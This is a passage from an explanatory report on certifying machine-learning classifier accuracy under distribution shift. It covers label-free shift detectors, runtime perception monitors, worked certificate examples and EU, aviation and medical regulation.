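An alarm that needs no labels could come sooner. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, developed the Detectron for this purpose. It builds on Goldwasser and colleagues' Rejectron algorithm, but instead of refusing the disputed inputs, it counts them to decide whether the data have changed:

1. Train a new classifier to fit the labelled source data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on a small sample of new inputs. Give each new input so little weight that disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more source example right.
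2. Remove the inputs on which the two disagree and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in all. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one of them disagreed.
3. Repeat the procedure 100 times with unseen source samples of the same size.
4. Raise an alarm if the share for the new inputs is higher than in 95% of the source runs.

The reasoning is that classifiers that fit the source data should mostly agree on familiar inputs, because those data determine the right answer there. A variant uses entropy, which measures how evenly the classifiers' average probabilities are spread over the classes.

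Ginsberg and colleagues tested both on 100 random samples of each size. Each table cell gives the percentage of samples in which the entropy variant detected the change, followed by the best result among seven other methods. All methods had a false-alarm rate of 5% on unchanged data.

| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 35 / 33 | 56 / 52 | 92 / 74 |
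| Tissue images from other hospitals | 97 / 42 | 100 / 62 | 100 / 89 |
| Heart patients from other health systems | 45 / 15 | 88 / 51 | 100 / 98 |

The Detectron uses fifty unlabelled inputs, far fewer than the number of labels in the betting example, but it tests a different claim. An alarm means that the new inputs leave more room for disagreement than source inputs do. It doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen, or by how much. All three changes in the table lowered accuracy, so these results don't show how often a harmless change would cause an alarm. The method also assumes covariate shift, and it can miss harmful changes if the type of classifier is too simple to express the relevant disagreements.

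Ginsberg and colleagues prove a result about samples that the new classifiers were not trained on. Ten or 20 inputs are too few to set some aside, so the practical test measures disagreement on the same inputs used for training and relies on a comparison with source runs. Too much training spoils this comparison because the new classifiers eventually learn to disagree on everything, including source inputs.

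The 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 52 weekly tests, an operator would have to set the rate for each test at about 0.1%. Only one source run in a thousand would exceed the threshold for that rate, so the operator could not estimate it from 100 runs and would need at least 1,000.

### Which changes are harmful?

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms from harmless changes in the data. A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a model for tabular data that has been trained on millions of artificial datasets. It takes a labelled table and some new rows, and predicts the new rows' labels without further training. Retraining the whole PFN for every check would take too much computation, so the paper's monitor, CALD, adjusts only the PFN's last layers.

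CALD sets aside some labelled source rows as an anchor. It then trains the last layers for 50 short steps to label the anchor correctly and, at the same time, to contradict the model's own predictions on a new batch. If the batch resembles the source data, the two goals conflict and the loss on the anchor stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, they interfere less and the loss falls further. CALD raises an alarm if the final loss is lower than in 95% of the runs with known source batches. With 50 such runs, the false-alarm probability on unchanged data is at most

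5% + 1/51 = 7%.

This guarantee does not cover the main experiments, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the training speed for each dataset using data they knew had shifted. They report that detection was similar on average with a fixed speed, and that false alarms were close to the limit.

The team tested 14 changes in batches of 128 rows, using two PFNs, TabICL and TabPFN. They called a change harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, as seven did. The table averages the published alarm rates separately for the seven harmful changes and the other seven.

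| Monitor | Alarms on harmful changes | Alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Classifier's confidence | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth, based on the network's gradients | 76% | 36% |
| D-MMD, a distance between populations | 94% | 83% |

CALD's best version detects as many harmful changes as a simple check of the classifier's confidence and raises somewhat fewer false alarms. It still raises an alarm for more than two in five harmless batches. Its alarm rate also varies greatly between datasets. On bank-marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, CALD raised an alarm for nearly every batch. On census income data, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the change, CALD raised no alarms, while 12 of the 15 other methods raised one for every batch.

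Nguyen and colleagues explain the remaining false alarms by looking at where the data change. Let M be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the correct label of each input stays the same, then

accuracy under P − accuracy under Q = Q(M) − P(M),

where P(M) and Q(M) are the shares of source and target inputs that lie in M. The gap has a sign. It is positive if such inputs become more common, negative if they become rarer, and zero if probability moves only among inputs the classifier gets right. When the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 50%, the share of inputs in M rises from 4.8% to 16%, and accuracy falls by 11.2 points.

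A monitor without labels has no access to M. CALD's anchor loss responds to changes among all inputs, including those outside M, so a large harmless change can trigger it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their signal separates new data from old when the change is extreme, but their theorem's condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they checked it. Direct measurements of the conflict between the two training goals agreed with the theory on nine of the ten. The method does not cover pure label shift or concept shift.

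### Three types of runtime monitor

Safety engineers usually monitor single inputs rather than whole batches, so that a system can reject a doubtful output before acting on it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide such monitors by what they check:

- An operating-domain monitor checks whether the system is in the conditions for which its designers intended it.
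- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input looks unlike the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs in the network's internal values or output that its answer is wrong.

The last check is necessary because an input's familiarity does not determine whether the classifier labels it correctly. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) stresses that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous, nor familiar ones always safe.

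Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each type on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The task is object detection rather than classification, but they counted each image as right or wrong. The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against a permitted approach. The out-of-distribution monitor checked four image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, against their usual range in training. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. All figures in the table are percentages of the 2,212 test images.

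| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out of distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out of model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that they complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 40.8% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught 8.2%. Accuracy on the accepted images rose only from 79.8% to 82.3%. The out-of-model-scope monitor alone raised it to 81.9% while rejecting 10.6% of the images. The operating-domain monitor has another justification, since nobody claims that the network works outside its domain, even if it happens to classify some of those images correctly.

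The monitors ranked differently when the team corrupted the images. Under the strongest noise, the network misclassified 81.6% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 4.7 percentage points of the errors. A moderate frosted blur was harder to detect. The network misclassified 38.6% of the blurred images, and the out-of-distribution monitor missed 32.7 percentage points of these errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors still reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

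Some monitors work without access to the network's internals. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, present SPROUT, which combines several measures of uncertainty to decide whether to reject a prediction. The aim is to turn wrong answers into missing ones, which the rest of the system can handle more easily. They tested SPROUT on 35 datasets with more than 20 classifiers and report that in some cases it rejected every wrong prediction.

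None of these checks on single inputs would detect the longer nights at the customer's site. Night photographs are within the operating domain and similar to the training images, so each one can pass even as their growing number lowers the accuracy.

### Certifying for an unknown future

Some changes follow a pattern, such as the alternation of calm and crisis in financial markets. An independent researcher, Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies what a certificate must allow for when nobody knows which state comes next. If a share π of the training data comes from crises and a share π′ of the future data will, then

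future error − training error = (π′ − π) × (error in crises − error in calm).

In the road example, night takes the place of crisis, and the same formula gives (0.5 − 0.1) × (30% − 2%) = 11.2 points. The developers can measure the error in each state, but they can't measure π′ in advance because it depends on future conditions.

Poudel argues that a certificate covering every possible future share must therefore include a penalty, which grows with the mismatch in shares and with how much the two states differ, as measured by the classifiers under consideration. He proves that if the training data contain no crises, then for any learning method, some possible kind of crisis causes a fixed amount of extra error, however large the sample.

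A long history may contain little information about crises. Suppose a crisis begins on 1% of calm days and ends on 4% of crisis days. Neighbouring days are then usually both calm or both crisis days, so Poudel's formula divides 2,000 trading days (about eight years) into only ten nearly independent blocks.

Poudel tested the penalty on 25 years of data from ten stock indices. Five types of model trained on eight years and predicted the direction of daily price changes over the next two. When he calculated the penalty from the share of crisis days that actually occurred, its rank correlation with the size of the change in error was 0.729. This correlation is partly built in, because the mismatch in shares is a factor in both quantities. When he used only the training years, the correlation was 0.084, indistinguishable from zero. Calm and crisis days were easy to tell apart, but he could not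 predict from the training years how many crisis days would follow.

The developers can avoid the penalty if they have labels from both states. If the error is the same in both, the formula gives a gap of zero for any future share. If the errors differ, the developers can certify the accuracy in the worse state. The road classifier's accuracy floor was lower for night photographs, at 60%, so its accuracy is at least 60% for every future mix of day and night, as long as neither kind of photograph changes.

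## What would a certificate have to show?

The last figure for the road classifier was an accuracy of at least 60% for every future mix of day and night. A buyer could do little with it without also knowing what counts as night, how many versions the developers tested before this one passed, and when the guarantee ends. A certificate that other people can rely on needs nine parts: the operating domain, the shifts it covers, a measure of success with a threshold, a confidence level, independent evidence, results by class and subgroup, evidence for the assumptions, a limit on unseen classes, and the conditions under which it expires.

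### Defining the claim

A system's operating domain is the written description of the conditions in which its makers intend it to be used. Without one, developers could excuse any failure by calling the conditions unusual. The concept comes from automotive safety. Dario and colleagues quote the definition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which includes "environmental, geographical, and/or time-of-day restrictions". They add that engineers usually turn to machine learning because they can't specify the conditions completely, so any written domain will probably leave something out.

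Engineers can define the domain by the system's surroundings, such as the hour and the weather, or by properties of the images, such as brightness. The two definitions can give different results, since a photograph taken in a tunnel at noon counts as day by the clock but night by brightness. If the developers measure night accuracy on photographs sorted by brightness and the customer counts night photographs by the clock, the customer will apply that accuracy to the wrong photographs.

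A domain lists conditions but not how often they occur. The developers' mix and the customer's mix both contain road photographs taken by day and by night, yet the classifier's accuracy is 95.2% on one and 84% on the other. So the developers must also state which shifts they cover. For example, they might allow the share of night photographs to rise to half while assuming that photographs of each kind stay the same.

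Accuracy can be the wrong measure. Fewer than 1% of the women in the London breast-screening trial had a cancer that screening found, so a program that cleared everyone would have been more than 99% accurate. A certificate for a screening program needs one minimum for the share of cancers it finds and another for the share of healthy women it clears. The developers should set both minimums before the test, because afterwards they could pick whatever values the classifier reached. They also have to keep the classifier's settings fixed. When the London team changed the thresholds for recalling women, the recall rates changed too, so the earlier results no longer applied to the system in use.

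### Supporting the claim

The confidence level has to apply to all the figures together. If developers calculate each of 20 floors with 95% confidence, up to one will be false on average.

The evidence has to be independent of the training. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a process in which developers produce the verification data separately from the training data. If the classifier fails verification, they collect more data or train again. Each new attempt gives them another chance to pass by luck, so they have to divide the accepted chance of a false pass among all the versions they test and tell the buyer how many there were.

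Ashmore and colleagues also allow developers to add examples chosen for a purpose, perhaps trucks half hidden behind trees. Such examples are good for finding faults, but the binomial method needs random selection, so developers can't count them as random draws.

The word "validation" can mislead a buyer into mistaking a development team's own checks for independent evidence. Ashmore and colleagues point out that in machine learning the word means a check that the team runs repeatedly during training, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs.

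Each assumption needs its own evidence, because test results on the source distribution P don't show how the target distribution Q will differ. The customer can use the cameras' clocks to document the share of photographs taken at night. It is harder to show that night photographs at a new site resemble those in the test, and labelled photographs from earlier sites are among the best evidence. If the classifier was right on 71% of night photographs at one site, 69% at another and 52% at a third, all in large samples, the developers can't assume that a fourth site will match the test.

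### Setting its limits

Separate floors for classes and subgroups can reveal poor accuracy that an average would hide, but they need a lot of data. Suppose the developers have 2,000 test photographs, divided equally among ten classes by day and by night, for 20 groups of 100. For 95% confidence in all 20 floors together, each can have only a 0.25% chance of being wrong. If the classifier is right on 98 of 100 day photographs of trucks, the floor for that group is about 90%. If it is right on 70 of 100 night photographs of trucks, the floor is about 56%. Developers who can't get enough labels for a useful floor in every group should at least name the classes and groups that lack one.

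Unseen classes need a separate limit, because a test sample from P contains no examples of them. If a share s of the new photographs shows objects not on the classifier's list, and the old accuracy floor applies to the rest, the new floor is the old one multiplied by 1 − s. Dario and colleagues use the term "semantic shift" for new classes, new attributes of known classes, and unusual interactions between objects. Of these, only new classes are certain to cause errors, because the classifier may still label a truck with a strange trailer as a truck.

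The last part is a set of conditions under which the certificate expires. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* describes a related idea, Schneider and Trapp's conditional safety certificate, which guarantees safety only under conditions that are checked while the system runs. The paper objects that such conditions can only be true or false, which may not capture the uncertainty of real traffic. Some conditions do have to be true or false, such as "the camera is the same model as in the test". For others, such as the share of night photographs, a formula can gradually lower the guaranteed accuracy instead of ending the guarantee.

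### A specimen

Suppose the developers test the road classifier on 1,000 random day photographs and 1,000 random night photographs. It gets 980 of the day photographs and 700 of the night photographs right. They give each group half of the 5% failure chance and apply the exact binomial method. The floor is 96.9% for day photographs and 67.0% for night photographs, and both hold together with at least 95% confidence. If a fraction q of the photographs are taken at night, accuracy is therefore at least

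96.9 − 29.9q percent.

This decreases as q rises, so for any share of night photographs up to half, the lowest value is at one half:

0.5 × 96.9% + 0.5 × 67.0% ≈ 82%.

The earlier test with only 100 night photographs gave a floor of 78% for the same mix. The formula holds for every q at once, so the customer can use it in June and December without dividing the failure chance again. A complete certificate could look like this:

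| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Public roads in one country, photographed with the model of camera used in the test. Night lasts from sunset to sunrise. |
| Shifts covered | Any share of night photographs from 0 to 50%. The photographs within each group come from the same population as in the test. |
| Measure and threshold | Share of photographs labelled correctly, at least 80% |
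| Result | At least 82% |
| Confidence level | 95% for all floors together |
| Independent evidence | 980 of 1,000 random day photographs and 700 of 1,000 random night photographs correct. The labellers took no part in training and did not see the classifier's answers. The developers tested only this version. |
| Classes and subgroups | Day 96.9%, night 67.0%. No floors for single classes. |
| Evidence for the assumptions | Camera clocks show the share of night photographs. Nothing yet shows that the photographs within each group stay the same. |
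| Unseen classes | None allowed. If they make up 3% of the photographs, the floor falls to 79.5%, below the threshold. |
| Expiry | After one year, or earlier if the camera or the classifier changes, night photographs exceed half in any month, or the classifier fails an audit |

The certificate's main gap is that it doesn't cover changes within either group. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 night photographs show rain, and the classifier is right on 60 of these and on 640 of the 800 dry ones. Its accuracy at night is then 30% in rain and 80% in dry weather. At a new site, half of the photographs are taken at night, and half of those show rain. Accuracy at night falls to 55%, and overall accuracy to 76.5%. The certified 82% is therefore false, although the camera, the roads and the share of night photographs all meet the certificate's conditions. With half of the photographs taken at night, the 82%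 figure is false whenever more than about 28% of those show rain.

The developers could treat rainy nights as a third group. From the same 2,000 labels, they could then certify about 73% for any site where at most half of the photographs are taken at night and at most half of those show rain. But they would have to think of rain in advance, and fog or dirty lenses could cause the same problem. The total variation inequality also covers changes that nobody has thought of. Rain's share of night photographs rises from 20% to 50%, a distance of 0.3 within the night group. Subtracting 30 points from the night floor gives an overall floor of 67%. This floor holds for every change up to that size at night, but it is six points lower than the floor from the three groups, and the developers still have to justify the 0.3.

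The audit in the last row can catch changes within the night group. Each quarter, the customer labels 200 random night photographs and ends the certificate if the classifier is wrong on 82 or more. As long as the night floor is true, the chance of a false alarm over four audits is below 5%. At the rainy site, where the classifier is wrong on 45% of night photographs, one audit would have about an 89% chance of detecting the change. The customer could rely on a false figure for up to three months before that audit.

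### Comparing the methods

The table shows what each family of methods could contribute to such a certificate.

| Family | Data needed | Assumption | Form of guarantee | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Labels from P | Q is the same as P | Floor on accuracy | Any harmful shift |
| Importance weighting | Labels from P, inputs from Q or the new group shares | Covariate shift, with no kind of input missing from P | Estimate, or a floor if the weights are known | Wrong weights |
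| Label-shift correction | Labels from P, the classifier's outputs on Q | Inputs within each class look the same | Estimate, or a floor with bounds on each class | A change within a class, such as a new scanner |
| Distance and confidence scores | Data from P, inputs from Q | The score follows accuracy as it did before | Estimate or alarm | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement bounds | Labels from P, inputs from Q | A trained critic disagrees with the classifier at least as much as the true labels do | Upper limit on error | A critic that is too weak |
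| Tests that may refuse | Labels from P, inputs from Q | Simple rules and, usually, a known source distribution | Upper limit on error, or no certificate | Not available for deep networks |
| Limit on the size of the shift | Labels from P | The shift stays within a stated distance | Floor for every population within that distance | A larger shift, or a floor too low to use |
| Randomised inputs | Labels from P | Every new input is an altered version of an old one | Floor for the randomised classifier | Changes of another kind |
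| Prediction sets | Labels from P with weights, or labels from Q | Correct weights, or calibration on Q | Average coverage | Long lists, or lost coverage after a new shift |
| Abstention under shift | Labels from P, inputs from Q | The same labelling rule, from a known class | Limit on wrong answers | Refusing almost everything |
| Labels from the new setting | Random labelled sample from Q | Correct labels | Floor under any shift up to the time of the sample | Cost, and later changes |
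| Sequential monitoring | Continuing labels from Q | Labelled cases are representative | Limit on false alarms | Late alarms |

The methods differ in whether an operator would notice a failure. Long lists, frequent refusals and very low floors are visible at once, and the operator can respond by collecting more data. A wrong weight, a weak critic or a shift larger than the stated limit produces a false figure that looks normal. Methods that can fail this way therefore need the most evidence for their assumptions, and the most direct way to check those assumptions is to obtain occasional labels from Q.

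### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and software for hiring or credit decisions. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, in its wording before the July 2026 amendments, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it.

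Article 15 thus requires providers to declare accuracy but not to give a bound under shift. It does not specify a confidence level, a population or a method of measurement. A provider of the road classifier who declared "95% accuracy" would have given a level and a measure, but a customer with many night photographs could not learn about the 84% from that declaration. The requirement of consistent performance comes closest to a rule about changed data. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their environment, for example through backup or fail-safe plans, but it does not specify how large a change a system must withstand. The Commission must work with bodies such as metrology authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

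Other articles of the Act as adopted in 2024 fill some of the gaps. Article 13 requires the instructions to mention known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, which for the road classifier would include darkness. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

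None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The regulation cites delays in technical standards as one reason for the change.

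Systems already on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit classifier bought in November 2027 without any accuracy declaration under Article 15, even if its borrowers changed completely. Such a change in the data can make a certificate of accuracy false, but it does not by itself bring an older system under the Act.

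### The standards behind the Act

The details will have to come from technical standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for harmonised standards on subjects that include accuracy and robustness. Once a reference to such a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement.

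The first citation was for a standard on quality management under Article 17. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the Commission had published the reference to this standard, EN 18286:2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the announcement to 19 October 2026. A provider can now gain this presumption for its procedures, but a well-run procedure doesn't guarantee that a classifier is accurate.

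Work on accuracy is at an earlier stage. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists a combined draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026. The committee then seems to have split it. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on Part 4, on accuracy (*AI trustworthiness framework*), and the same date for Part 5, on robustness. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says Part 4 provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy in any sector. A standard this broad will probably not set a minimum accuracy for road photographs or list the shifts a certificate has to cover.

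Standards bodies are also drafting more specific documents. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists a European draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, prEN 18281, and an international one on measuring performance in classification and regression, ISO/IEC 4213. ISO (2025) has a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. These documents could standardize how developers measure accuracy, which would make declared figures comparable. Following them would produce a bound on accuracy under shift only if they also required developers to state their assumptions about the shift and give evidence for them.

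To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on AI standards that receive a positive result in the public enquiry. The committee will address comments from the enquiry in the next version, so a first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already reported. Until the harmonised standards are ready, providers can turn to non-binding advice such as the *Robustness guideline*, which Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, intends for this interim period.

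DIN SPEC 92005, the German specification that cites SafeML, covers uncertainty in machine-learning predictions. It is voluntary, so it can't require anyone to declare an accuracy, prove a bound or monitor a system. The citation also doesn't make SafeML's distance a bound on error.

### Aviation and medical devices

In their review, Tambon and colleagues explain why safety standards for vehicles and aircraft, which are much older than those for machine learning, don't fit machine learning systems. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires tests of the conditions that lead to each decision in the program code. A trained network learns its rules from data, without anyone writing such conditions, so its specification has to cover the data and the training as well.

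A standard for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 21448, comes closer to addressing changed data. It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the system has failed, as can happen when a road classifier is used at night. But Tambon and colleagues found no strict criteria in it for unfamiliar inputs or uncertainty. They also describe an alternative to DO-178C from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, which has three requirements. The description of the intended behaviour must be correct and complete, the system must match it under foreseeable operating conditions, and any extra parts must cause no unacceptable harm. An accuracy certificate could support the second requirement. Tambon and colleagues noted that the FAA's approach had no clear checklist and that few seemed to have adopted it.

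In Europe, EASA comes closest to asking for a bound. In its concept papers on machine learning, the agency asks applicants to define the operating domain, give quantified guarantees that performance carries over to unseen data, and monitor whether inputs stay within the domain. In November 2025 it opened its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation. Guarantees about unseen data usually assume the data come from the same population as the test, so they don't cover a change in the mix of inputs within the domain. An aircraft that starts flying mostly at night could stay within the domain while its landing system became less accurate. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA also stresses detecting inputs unlike the training data, but such checks can miss a change in the mix too.

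The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts more weight on measured performance and monitoring. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and by patient subgroup, and describe how they will monitor the device in use. These recommendations do not include a bound under shift. The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes to a device, with the tests that each new version must pass. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan covers changes to the software, so a hospital whose patients or scanners change still depends on monitoring to find out whether the reported performance holds.
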